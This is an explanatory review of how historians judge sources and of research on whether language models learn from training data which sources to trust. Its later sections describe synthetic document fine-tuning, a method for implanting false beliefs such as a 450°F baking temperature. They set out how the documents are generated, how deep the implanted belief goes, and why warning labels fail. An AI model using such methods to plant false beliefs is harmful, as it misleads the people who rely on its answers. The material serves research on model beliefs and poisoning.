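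A false document is still good evidence about its author. Later scholars found that the Donation's phrasing matches papal documents of the 750s and 760s. Coleman concludes that it probably came from the papal chancery under Paul I, when the popes were breaking away from the emperor in Constantinople and wanted a legal basis for power they had already taken. The Donation is worthless as evidence about the fourth century but very informative about papal ambitions in the eighth. Its genre is still disputed. Fried (2007), in *Donation of Constantine and Constitutum Constantini*, treats it as a fiction that later readers misinterpreted.

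### Historians and students at Lexington

Wineburg (1991), in *On the Reading of Historical Texts*, tested whether historians read this way. Eight historians and eight high-achieving high-school seniors thought aloud while reading eight documents about the battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolution in 1775. The documents included eyewitness accounts, a school textbook and an extract from a historical novel. Baron (2012), in *Understanding Historical Thinking at Historic Sites*, lists the three habits Wineburg identified: looking at a document's source before reading it, comparing documents with each other, and placing each one in its time and place.

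The historians looked at the source first 98 percent of the time, and the students did so 31 percent of the time. The historians ranked the textbook the least trustworthy document, below even the novel. In the textbook, the colonists "stood their ground", which contradicts both British and American accounts from the time. One student with perfect grades ranked the textbook the most trustworthy, as "just reporting the facts".

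Knowledge of the Revolution doesn't explain the gap. Half the historians worked in other fields, and two of the students did better than one of the historians on a quiz about the period.

One student distrusted the novel while reading it but had absorbed details from it by the last document. A historian also remembered a detail about the colonists' battle formation but forgot its source. The historian turned back, saw that it came from the novel, and rejected it. Checking the source again protected the historian from this kind of forgetting, which psychologists use to explain the sleeper effect.

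Reading for hidden motives can also mislead. Two historians took the word "peasants" in a diary from the period as a sign of class contempt, but Wineburg notes that it could simply mean people who worked the land.

The habits of checking and comparing sources seem easier to teach than the judgement behind them. In *Revisiting Lexington Green*, Jay (2021) repeated the task with ten students whose school taught historical thinking in all its history courses. They checked sources and compared documents more often than the 1991 students had. But they tended to rate each source as simply reliable or unreliable, and they compared documents in pairs without considering how all eight fitted together.

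### Lateral reading

Historians did much worse on the web. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year Stanford students judge information online. In one task, participants compared articles on bullying from two medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members, while the American College of Pediatricians has an estimated 200 to 500 and broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Another task used minimumwage.com, a site that looks like a research institute's but is the work of a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. In the last task, participants had five minutes to find out who had paid for a lawsuit against teacher tenure in California.

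| Average score | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| College website (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Academy website (out of 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Minimum wage website (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Funding of the lawsuit (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Every fact-checker considered the Academy more reliable than the College. Five historians wouldn't commit themselves, and 60 percent of the students chose the College.

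The fact-checkers succeeded through lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what others say about its source. One spent eight seconds on the College's page before looking the group up on Wikipedia. Most of the historians stayed on the College's website and judged it by what they found there. Seven of the ten mentioned the article's list of references as a sign of quality.

Historical training could even be a handicap. In the lawsuit task, one historian spent nearly three minutes on a primary source, a court filing that didn't contain the backer's name. The students found the name fastest, averaging 1 minute 42 seconds against 2 minutes 8 seconds for the fact-checkers, but they often took it from a partisan site without checking.

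These were small groups, and two of the three tasks favoured lateral reading because the websites revealed little about who was behind them. Lateral reading also depends on testimony, since the fact-checkers had to know which newspapers and reference sites to trust. When one historian searched for minimumwage.com, a whole page of results came from the organisation under investigation. Jay (2025), in *Why history instruction is critical for combating online misinformation*, argues that people need background knowledge of a subject as well as skill in assessing evidence.

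### What a language model could check

A language model could do much of internal criticism with only the document in its prompt. It could split the text into separate claims, find contradictions such as the two references to Constantinople, and consider what a named author stood to gain. Given several documents, it could look for the shared errors that indicate copying. It could also notice that "satraps" is wrong for a Roman decree, if it had learned the period's usage in training. But a careful forger avoids such mistakes, so a document that passes these tests may still be false.

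Much of external criticism requires evidence from outside the text. A plain transcription omits the handwriting and the parchment. Information about the coins and the date of the earliest surviving copy is in museum and archive records, which someone would have to supply or the model would have to search for. For a web page, the equivalent evidence includes archived versions, ownership records and other people's reports about the publisher. A model needs a search tool to read laterally, although it may have learned something about a well-known publisher in training.

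During training, the model can't pause to look up a document's source elsewhere. Developers can label the document with its source, such as a web address, but the model must still learn from other documents how far to trust that site.

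## Can a model learn from its training data which sources to believe?

A model can learn to believe one source more than another if the rest of its training data usually agrees with that source. Two small studies demonstrated this in 2023 and 2024, using artificial facts and invented sources. A pretrained model may already associate a name like Wikipedia with accuracy, so observing how trust develops required sources the model had never seen.

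### Random strings as sources

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a database of 4,000 famous people. They gave each person a random string as an alias. A "definition" was a very short document containing a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag, a string of six random characters, represented the source.

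For each person they also wrote six questions with answers, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. The questions used the alias, so one might ask what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". Every definition and every question was a separate training document, so the model could connect a definition to its questions only through its weights.

The fine-tuning had two stages. In the first, definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers about the same alias, and definitions with the other tag never did. For example, a document with the unreliable tag might define abc as Socrates, while the answers about abc described someone who had lived in the United Kingdom. The second stage used only definitions, which introduced new aliases for new people. Some had the reliable tag and some had the unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked the model about the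 new aliases.

The model's answers followed the new definitions more often when those definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so it had internalised the reliable source's definitions more, rather than simply memorising them better.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because nobody designed the training to produce it. The second stage contained no questions that a good definition could help answer, so it gave the model no incentive to treat the tags differently. The model did so because the first stage had changed how it learned from later documents.

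In this experiment, "reliable" means only "consistent with the other documents." The model had no other way to judge a tag, because xyz is Cleopatra only within the training data. If most of those documents had been wrong about something real, the model would have learned to trust a source that shared their errors just as much.

### What made the effect stronger or weaker

The effect grew as the tags better predicted which definitions were true. When definitions with each tag matched the answers half the time, the tags had no influence, and what the model internalised depended on whether each definition matched the answers about its own alias. When 95 percent of definitions with the reliable tag were true and 95 percent of those with the unreliable tag were false, the tag mattered more than the match, and the model internalised false definitions from the reliable source more than true definitions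 from the unreliable one.

That is too much deference. A source that is right 95 percent of the time deserves a lot of trust about an alias when there is no other evidence. But the training data also contained five answers about each of these aliases, and a careful reader who saw all five contradict a definition would conclude that the source had made one of its rare mistakes.

The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. Size may matter only because larger models have learned more facts. A model can detect that the answers about abc don't fit Socrates only if it has learned roughly where and when he lived.

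The effect appeared clearly only when the person's name came last in the definition, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". When the name came before the alias, the model did badly at connecting the two. This matches an earlier finding called the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is A". A model would therefore be less likely to learn to trust a newspaper that wrote "Cleopatra, also known as xyz" than one that put the alias first.

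The effect also weakened as the batch size (the number of documents processed before each adjustment of the weights) grew. When one batch contained nearly the whole dataset, the effect practically disappeared, but the model also became worse at the task overall, so it's hard to say that batch size was the cause.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the effect in several other settings, including with questions about books and films, with Meta's Llama 2 7B, and with an image-recognition network trained on grids of handwritten digits. It also appeared, weakly, in a tiny model that they trained from scratch on a number puzzle, so it doesn't depend on pretraining. When they gave the tiny model many more example questions about each alias, it answered new questions almost perfectly, and true definitions no longer made a difference. A model may learn which sources to trust only while those sources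 improve its predictions.

### The source with no record

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also asked the model directly, "What is the name of xyz?" The gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was wider on this question than on the usual ones. But some of the second-stage definitions had a third tag that the model had never seen before, and on this test it did better with those than with definitions from the reliable source, which doesn't fit the simple explanation.

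The 4-year-olds in the experiments by Pasquini and colleagues seemed to trust everyone at first and withdraw trust after errors. A model that did the same would trust a new source about as much as a perfect one, but not more. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain the result. The fine-tuning included no questions asking for a name, so the learned preference for the reliable tag may not have carried over fully to this kind of question. When they trained the model on all the documents in a single stage, it favored the reliable tag.

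Until someone explains the anomaly, the experiment is better evidence that models learn to discount bad sources than that they learn to give good ones extra weight.

### Two possible mechanisms

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations, which are compatible. The gradient-alignment hypothesis concerns what happens while the model is learning. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that shows how the model's error on a document would change if that weight increased slightly. Training on a definition moves the weights a small step against its gradient. For the simplest form of training, the effect of that step on a related question is approximately

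change in error on the question ≈ −(step size) × (gradient of definition · gradient of question)

The dot is the inner product, which is large and positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. In that case, learning "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" also makes "Queen" a more likely answer to what xyz did. If the two gradients are at right angles, the model can memorise the definition without affecting the answer.

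On this hypothesis, the first stage leaves the weights in a state where gradients are better aligned for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this after the first stage, using definitions and questions the model hadn't yet trained on, and found the predicted difference. The squared distance between the gradients showed no such pattern or even the opposite, probably because the reliable tag's gradients were larger overall. Small batches are known to push training towards states where gradients align, which would explain the batch-size result, but it remains unclear what produces the alignment.

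The selective-retrieval hypothesis is that the model stores definitions from the two sources in slightly different places among its weights, and learns in the first stage to retrieve mainly from where the reliable ones are when answering. It would then store new definitions in the same places as old ones with the same tag.

To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. While the model processed a question about an alias, the probe had to say which tag the alias's definition had carried. It did no better than guessing. It couldn't even tell whether the alias had had a definition. (When definitions began with the alias instead of the tag, the probes succeeded.)

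So the model probably doesn't recall, when it answers, that a claim came from a bad source. This differs from the sleeper effect in people, where a reminder of the source can lead them to discount the claim again. If the model discounts a claim by learning it less thoroughly during training, there is no forgotten discount for a reminder to restore.

Models keep some information about the origin of what they learn. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that after a model was fine-tuned in six rounds, its internal activity for material from the different rounds lay along a straight line, in the order of training. Knowing when the model learned something doesn't identify who said it, but the result shows that facts in the weights can keep some trace of their history.

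Another interpretation is that the model learns that one tag means "this is true" and the other means "this is false". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this helpful but incomplete, because nothing in the training required the model to apply those meanings to new definitions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the same behaviour as inference to an explanation. The model comes to act as if the source is reliable because that would make the answers in the training data likely. This describes well what a sensible reader would do, but it does not explain how the model's weights produce this behaviour.

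### TechNews and BusinessNews

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues ran a similar test on a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. They invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting accounts of what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained unsourced descriptions that agreed with one of the two sources. For the other 20, it contained only the conflicting reports. After fine-tuning, the researchers asked the model what those 20 chatbots did.

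They varied how often the unattributed descriptions agreed with TechNews. BusinessNews was right in all the other cases.

| How often TechNews was right | Answers that followed TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

These figures are averages over five runs. They show that the model could do more than recognise a perfect record, which was all the 3-year-olds could do. At 75 percent, it also chose the better source far more consistently than the 4-year-olds had, though it had much more evidence.

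Someone who has to pick one answer and knows that TechNews is right three times out of four should follow it nearly every time. They should also expect to be wrong a quarter of the time, but the experiment didn't measure the model's confidence.

The last row should be 50 percent. The extra ten points could be chance, or GPT-3 may have favored claims about chatbots from a source named TechNews from the start. Using random strings as source names avoids that initial bias.

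The model only had to recall a description. In other experiments in the same paper, Berglund and colleagues asked models to behave as a chatbot would, such as by replying in German, which was considerably harder. When they combined that task with sources of different reliability, the early results were inconclusive. A model might therefore repeat the better source's account of a medicine when asked about it, but fail to use that account when recommending a treatment.

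### Newspapers, novels and invented mastheads

No one seems to have published a repeat of the two-stage experiment on a current frontier model, or on the kind of text that developers use for pretraining. In the closest later test, *Formality is Favored* (2024), Li, Cao and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 2 7B. They invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects of study and employers. One version might read like a newspaper and the other like a novel. They fine-tuned the model on both versions, then checked which one it assigned a higher probability.

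| Styles in conflict | How often the model preferred the version in the first style |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Good spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

The fine-tuning data gave the model no reason to favor either style, so these preferences came from pretraining. The preference for newspapers was just as strong when Li and colleagues wrote the test sentences like a novel, so it didn't come only from matching the style of those sentences. Other models had the same preferences, including two trained mainly on Chinese, and in the Pythia family the preference for newspapers was stronger in larger models.

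Genre therefore affects what a model learns, and in a sensible direction, but the effect is weak. A reader who knew that one biography came from a newspaper and the other from a novel would favor the newspaper almost every time, while the model did so less than two-thirds of the time. The test isn't quite fair, though, because the "novels" were the same lists of facts in flowery language, beginning with phrases like "Once upon a time", and a reader might reasonably take them for overwritten biographies.

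Li and colleagues then tested where such preferences come from. They put the name of an invented newspaper at the start of each biography and added neutral biographies that supported one group of newspapers more than another. When the support was equal, the model showed no preference. As the support became more unequal, the model increasingly favored the better-supported newspapers, even about people with no supporting text. It also learned to use issue numbers, a subtler cue, when every biography came from the same publication and other documents supported only the issues numbered below 1,000.

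This matches what Krasheninnikov and Berglund found, but with a different model and somewhat more natural text. Li and colleagues also showed that the same process can undo what the model learned in pretraining. The model's preference for newspapers disappeared when neutral biographies supported the newspaper and the novel equally, and it came to prefer novels when nine out of ten biographies supported the novel.

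They conclude that a model trusts whatever features go with agreement in the rest of the data. This rule often works, because careful sources tend to agree with each other, but it fails when sources agree because they copied the same text. Suppose a hundred websites reprint the bottler's press release about the spring water and one medical journal contradicts it. By this rule, each site gains credibility from the other ninety-nine, and the journal loses some. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar worry about conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings, which can look well supported just because they are widespread.

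Training can also implant a false claim when every new document on the subject supports it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned models on machine-written documents that assumed a false claim, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. Telling a model to think critically about how reliable its knowledge was and letting it reason longer made almost no difference. In one example, the model acknowledged that 350°F was common advice and still decided on 450°F. Krasheninnikov, Berglund and Li all showed their models when each source had been right or wrong, but documents that all assume the same claim contain no such record and no dissenting source for the model to prefer.

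### When nothing marks the source

Much of the disagreement in a training corpus has no useful label. Krestnikov's mathematics experiments, described earlier, tested what training does in that case. In the main experiments, each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

The usual way to test such a model is to show it the correct answer and one wrong answer and check which it assigns a higher probability. Krestnikov points out that this test is biased. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong answers. A model that has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong, and can't predict which error will appear, gives the correct answer 50 percent of the probability and each wrong answer about 4 percent. The correct answer then wins every comparison, even though the model doesn't favor correct answers over wrong ones overall.

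Krestnikov's alternative is to add up the probability of every wrong answer that the error-making program could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer)]

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores exactly 50 percent, no matter how many forms the errors take. The table compares the two measures for models of four sizes. The last column gives results for the case where all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed one false rule.

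| Parameters | Share for correct answers, random errors | Correct answer wins the pairwise test, random errors | Share for correct answers, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest model assigned 59.0 percent of the probability to the correct answers, a real but modest preference that the pairwise test greatly exaggerates. Small models spread some probability over answers that never appeared in training, so their low shares don't mean that they preferred false answers. Even when Krestnikov trained the smallest model on similar problems with no errors, it assigned only 64 percent to the correct answers.

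No model preferred the truth when the false answers followed a consistent rule. The shares are slightly below 50 percent because the false answers were a little shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to be more probable. Among answers of equal length, the largest model scored 49.3 percent.

A similar contrast appeared when the 86-million-parameter models solved new problems themselves. Those trained with random errors were right 53 percent of the time, and those trained with a consistent false rule were right 36 percent of the time.

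### The compression explanation and its withdrawal

In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov attributed the contrast to compression. A model that predicts text well has in effect found a short description of it. The rules of arithmetic are short, and they account for every correct solution. Random errors follow no rule, so the model must memorise each one. A consistent false rule can be as short as the true one, in which case training would favour neither. On this account, the more complicated a false system is, the more strongly training should work against it.

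Krestnikov has since withdrawn this claim, because the two experiments designed to support it no longer do so under the better measure. One varied the number of false rules. Going from one rule to two raised the correct answer's success in the pairwise test from 47 to 79 percent, which had looked like strong support, but the share barely moved, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. The other experiment made a single false rule more complicated by giving it between 1 and 64 stored numbers. The preference for truth rose from 56 to 72 percent when measured against the one wrong answer in the corpus, but fell from 56 to 51 percent when measured against all the wrong answers the rule could have given. In both cases, the model had been unsure which wrong answer would appear, and on the old test this uncertainty looked like a preference for the truth.

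Whether the model can learn to predict the error does seem to matter. In a later experiment with models of 474 million parameters, each wrong answer came from the same set of possibilities but was chosen in different ways. The correct answers' share was 55 percent when the choice was random and 43 percent when it depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, a rule that a model can learn. Even with that rule, the correct answer remained more probable than the wrong answer the rule selected. The lower share might reflect less confidence in the correct answer rather than a move towards the false system, and Krestnikov's data can't separate the two.

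### Why consistent falsehoods are harder to reject

A historian who finds the same error in eighteen manuscripts infers that the scribes copied from each other. A language model in training learns the repeated error because doing so improves its predictions. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out because they differ from each other, but propaganda, advertising campaigns and popular myths repeat the same wrong answer many times. Removing pages that disagree with the rest of the training corpus would not remove these errors.

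Krestnikov's main texts were mathematics problems, which limits how far the result extends. Each problem stands alone, so a false rule for factoring contradicts only the correct solutions to factoring problems. A false claim about history or medicine usually conflicts with many other facts, as the Donation of Constantine conflicted with the coins.

A smaller experiment with Wikipedia suggests that the problem isn't confined to mathematics. Krestnikov replaced names consistently throughout a set of paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". He then trained models on an equal mixture of original and altered text. The original text scored higher than the altered text in 46 to 49 percent of comparisons. However, false text is rarely this consistent. The models were also tiny by current standards, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones.

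### Older accounts: frequency and personas

Researchers had suspected since at least 2021 that models repeat popular errors. That year, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions, such as whether blood type affects personality, that people often answer wrongly because of a misconception. They found that larger models were generally less truthful, presumably because they had learned the misconceptions better. Wei, Tay and Le reported in 2022 that the trend reverses in still larger models, so TruthfulQA no longer supports the idea that scale alone makes models less truthful.

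The simplest explanation for such errors is frequency. Kang and Choi argued in 2023 that models tend to answer with words that often appear near the subject of a question, even when another answer is correct. A model might name Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" and "Canada" occur together so often. Krestnikov's results with a more common false rule also show that frequency matters. But it can't explain everything, because Li and colleagues gave their models equal numbers of conflicting biographies and still found preferences.

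*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed that models group authors by shared features. The BBC and the *New York Times* write in a similar style and agree on many facts, so a model can treat them as one type of author, or persona, that is usually right. It could then expect a new author of that type to be right too, even on subjects it has not seen that author write about.

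Their clearest evidence comes from a small model they trained from scratch on arithmetic by imaginary authors. Each operation had a true and a false interpretation. In one version of the data, some authors were usually right about every operation and others were usually wrong. When a new author got three operations right, the model predicted that the author would get a fourth right too. In another version, each author was right about some operations and wrong about others, so no group of authors was generally truthful. The model trained on this version generalised erratically, and predicted wrong answers even from an author who had been right about everything so far.

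They also fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chatbot model, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions. Its truthfulness on unrelated questions rose from 39 to 74 percent according to an automatic judge, and from 32 to 58 percent according to human judges. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered these scores to 10 and 7 percent. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training switched the model to a truthful persona that it already had. But the model may simply have learned to answer "no" more often, which they acknowledge is often the right answer to a TruthfulQA question. On a separate set of misconceptions, true answers raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, which is within the margin of error, though false answers still lowered it to 31 percent.

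The persona account fits well with the later finding that models favor formal text, and it has the same weakness. Joshi and colleagues don't know which features define the truthful persona, and some may be superficial. If the features are good spelling and a sober tone, then a crank's well-edited writing will pass as truthful, much as most of the historians who looked at minimumwage.com took it for a research institute.

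### Disagreement in real training data

Recent work has started to examine real disagreements on the web. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, collected 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which web pages differ, keeping only those for which they found independent support for both answers. One is about Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some pages give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. They tested 32 recent models on the questions without giving them any documents. The best, Kimi K3, gave both answers 52 percent of the time and only one 45 percent.

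Pan and colleagues counted how many pages in a public web corpus supported each answer. The larger the majority for one answer, the more often models gave only that one. Models gave both answers more often when more pages supported the minority one. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so these counts stand in for what the models were trained on, and the link between page counts and answers is a correlation. The test also rewards a model for repeating both dates, but a historian would want to know which source was closer to the event.

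Corrections are a harder case, because the wrong version may come from an excellent source, and a model can't learn to distrust it from a correction that isn't in the training data. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked at European Union laws that were first published with mistakes the EU later corrected in separate notices. One public dataset of legal texts still contained 1,989 of the 2,082 errors that Gracia could check. A corpus of scientific papers contained about 12,200 that journals had since retracted, and for 79 percent of a sample of these, the corpus didn't mention the retraction anywhere.

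Gracia then asked five models 59 questions whose answers depended on a correction, without showing them any documents. Most of the 295 answers matched neither the error nor the correction, and only one was an admission of not knowing. Of the 127 that matched one or the other, 45 percent matched the error, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing between the two. For instance, all five models answered that a safety test for food packaging was optional, but the corrected law requires it.

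These errors may not come from the datasets that Gracia examined. A model trained on the legal texts was no more inclined towards the uncorrected versions than its base model was. The study also relied on an AI model for nearly all its judgements, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool.

The most useful result came from showing the models both versions of a passage and asking which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53 percent of the time, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever came second. When each version carried its date and a note saying whether it was the original or the correction, those four models chose correctly at least 99 percent of the time. They could therefore use a document's status when it was in the prompt. Gracia didn't test whether the same label would work in training data, where the model has to learn the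 text and its status together and remember both later.

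## Does labelling a training document as false or fictional stop the model from believing it?

Labelling a training document as false or fictional usually doesn't stop the model from believing it, unless the claim is so implausible that the model already had good reason to reject it. The best evidence comes from *Believe It or Not*, the study that implanted the 450°F baking temperature. In some versions of that experiment, every training document opened with a notice that its content was false. The models in Gracia's tests could use a note about a document's status when the note was in the prompt, but notes in training documents had much less effect.

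### How to implant a false claim

Slocum and colleagues call their method synthetic document fine-tuning. It begins with several paragraphs describing a world in which the chosen claim is true. For the claim that traders unconsciously favour prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence, the description includes an invented institute's analysis of 14 million trades.

A second language model then lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles. It proposes specific documents of each kind, writes them and revises them once. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers add 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tune the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining. In most experiments they use Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and implant one claim at a time.

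They chose 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example of a false claim |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
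| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Models typically began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and blatant errors took more.

### Measuring how deep a belief goes

A model may repeat a claim without believing it. Slocum and colleagues therefore measure belief depth, meaning how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining.

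The first test is whether the model uses the claim in other tasks. For the baking temperature, the tasks are writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judges whether each answer fits the false account or the true one.

Slocum and colleagues also challenged the fine-tuned models by telling them they had just been fine-tuned on something false, asking them to find the error in a passage that stated the claim, or having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The models mostly stood by the false claims, except the blatantly false ones. Models that had received the claim only in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, also used it in other tasks but often dropped it when challenged.

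The last measure is internal representation. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the correct facts as false. A stricter probe tested for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. It detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

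These measures can give conflicting results. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

### What the warnings did

The shortest warning described the text as "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data" in order "to make them believe something false". A longer one also summarised the false account and identified its errors. Slocum and colleagues tried similar warnings on invented chats between a user and an assistant, which can implant a claim roughly as well as documents can. In other versions, they told the model to pretend that the false account was true. They removed all these additions before questioning the model.

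| Added to every training text | Blatant errors | More plausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Short warning, on documents | Weaker belief | Little or no effect |
| Longer warning, on documents | Weaker belief | Little or no effect |
| Warning, in chats | Weaker belief | No effect |
| Instruction to pretend, on documents | No belief | Weaker belief when the model compared the full true and false accounts |
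| Instruction to pretend, in chats | No belief | No belief |

More conspicuous wording didn't help. One version announced "a fake document from Makebelievistan", and it too left the plausible claims intact.

The model could understand the warnings, since it easily identified a labelled document as false when asked whether the document was trustworthy. Even without labels, Llama rated the documents on most subjects as highly artificial, and it still learned from them. Slocum and colleagues can't tell whether the model doesn't use this ability during training or recognises the falsehood and absorbs the claim anyway.

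Warnings in chats failed, so the chat format alone can't explain why the instruction to pretend worked. The instruction may have worked because it contained the whole false account, so the model could predict the assistant's replies by copying from it and had less to store in its weights. But the longer warning also summarised the false account and didn't protect the model. Anthropic describes a similar result for behaviour, called inoculation prompting, in which telling a model to misbehave during training makes it better behaved afterwards.

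### Authority in training and in the prompt

The apparent authority of the people and institutions in the documents made no clear difference either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none, and models believed the claims equally well in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Li and colleagues found that models favored newspapers over novels, but their sources contradicted each other, while Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim.

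Authority mattered more in the prompt. The researchers gave the fine-tuned models a full account of the truth. It influenced them least in the system prompt, more when a user presented it, especially a confident and authoritative one, and most when it appeared as a web page returned by a search.

An ordinary model that received the false account from a web search usually accepted it about as readily as a fine-tuned model accepted the true one, so the models weren't simply recognising the truth. It makes some sense to treat a search result as better evidence than an instruction, although anyone can publish a web page.

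### Invented events in ordinary formats

Fiction in a training corpus often has no label. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of documents about made-up events to study how models memorise facts. OpenAI's GPT-4o invented the events and wrote them up as news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. The researchers then fine-tuned models on a mixture of about 5 percent fiction and 95 percent ordinary web text.

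In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B trained on documents about two-thirds of a set of events and then answered four-option questions about all of them. Its accuracy rose from 31.9 to 45.3 percent on the events it had read about, and almost as much, from 30.5 to 43.4 percent, on the events it hadn't.

Reading about an event therefore added only about half a percentage point of improvement. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learned general patterns in the fictional documents rather than individual facts. Some of the improvement came from a flaw in the questions. The phrase "Western and Eastern" appeared as an option in nearly a third of them, often where it made no sense, and the model learned to stop choosing it, which accounts for between a quarter and a third of the answers it newly got right.

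A correct answer about a fictional event also doesn't show that the model believes the event happened, because a reader can know a novel's plot without believing it. Belief depth is a better test because it requires the model to use the claim for something other than answering questions about it.

The form of the text did matter. The models quickly memorised structured outlines of the events, but training on these outlines improved their answers less than training on the varied documents did. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that a greater variety of documents made models more likely to use a false claim in other tasks.

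### Tying a belief to a tag

A model might keep false claims separate if its training taught it when to use them. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make belief depend on a tag, so that a single model would believe any claim placed inside the tag. This would let safety researchers study the model's behaviour under false beliefs without fine-tuning a new model each time.

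Researchers put a tag containing the relevant claim before each training document and trained the model to predict only the document. They then put new claims in the tag and asked the model questions. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the claim without naming the tag or the prompt as its source. Before this training, Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, met this standard 9 percent of the time on simple questions. The rate rose to 65 percent after training on 100 claims and to 86 percent after training on 10,000.

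When trained on the documents alone, the model expressed the beliefs even when the tag was absent. This leakage was 0.56 at the lowest of three learning rates (which set how far each training step moves the weights) and 0.77 at the highest. To reduce the leakage, Sutradhar and Roger added ordinary questions whose tag was missing, empty or filled with an irrelevant claim, along with the original model's answers. These examples taught the model what to do when the tag didn't apply.

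They also tested whether the training had damaged the model's general ability to tell what is real. The table shows the average probability each model gave to fictional things being real, including famous ones such as Hogwarts and newly invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite.

| Model | Famous fictional things | Newly invented things |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Fine-tuned on one false claim, no tag | 6.3% | 34.3% |
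| Fine-tuned on many claims, with the tag | 0.9% | 11.6% |

The tagged model did better than the untagged ones, but the tag may not be the reason. That model's training also included the ordinary questions and documents about true facts.

Another test used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity into the words it points towards. At the end of the tag, the lens's top ten words for the original model included an average of 0.53 words such as "false" or "wrong" when the claim was false, and almost none when it was true. After training, they included almost none in either case. The training also weakened this signal for false statements elsewhere in the prompt, so the change was not entirely confined to the tag.

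Sutradhar and Roger often count as failure what a reader would want. When the original model went along with a claim in the tag, it almost always said where the claim came from, much as a historian writes "Thucydides states". After training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on new claims about 90 percent of the time, but it did so without naming the prompt in at most 20 percent of cases. The researchers trained some of the smaller models further to stop mentioning the source, and acknowledge that this may have changed what the models said more than what they believed.

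### Why warnings fail

One explanation is that the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, rewards a model for predicting the document's words whatever the label says:

loss = − sum over positions t of log P(token t | label, tokens before t)

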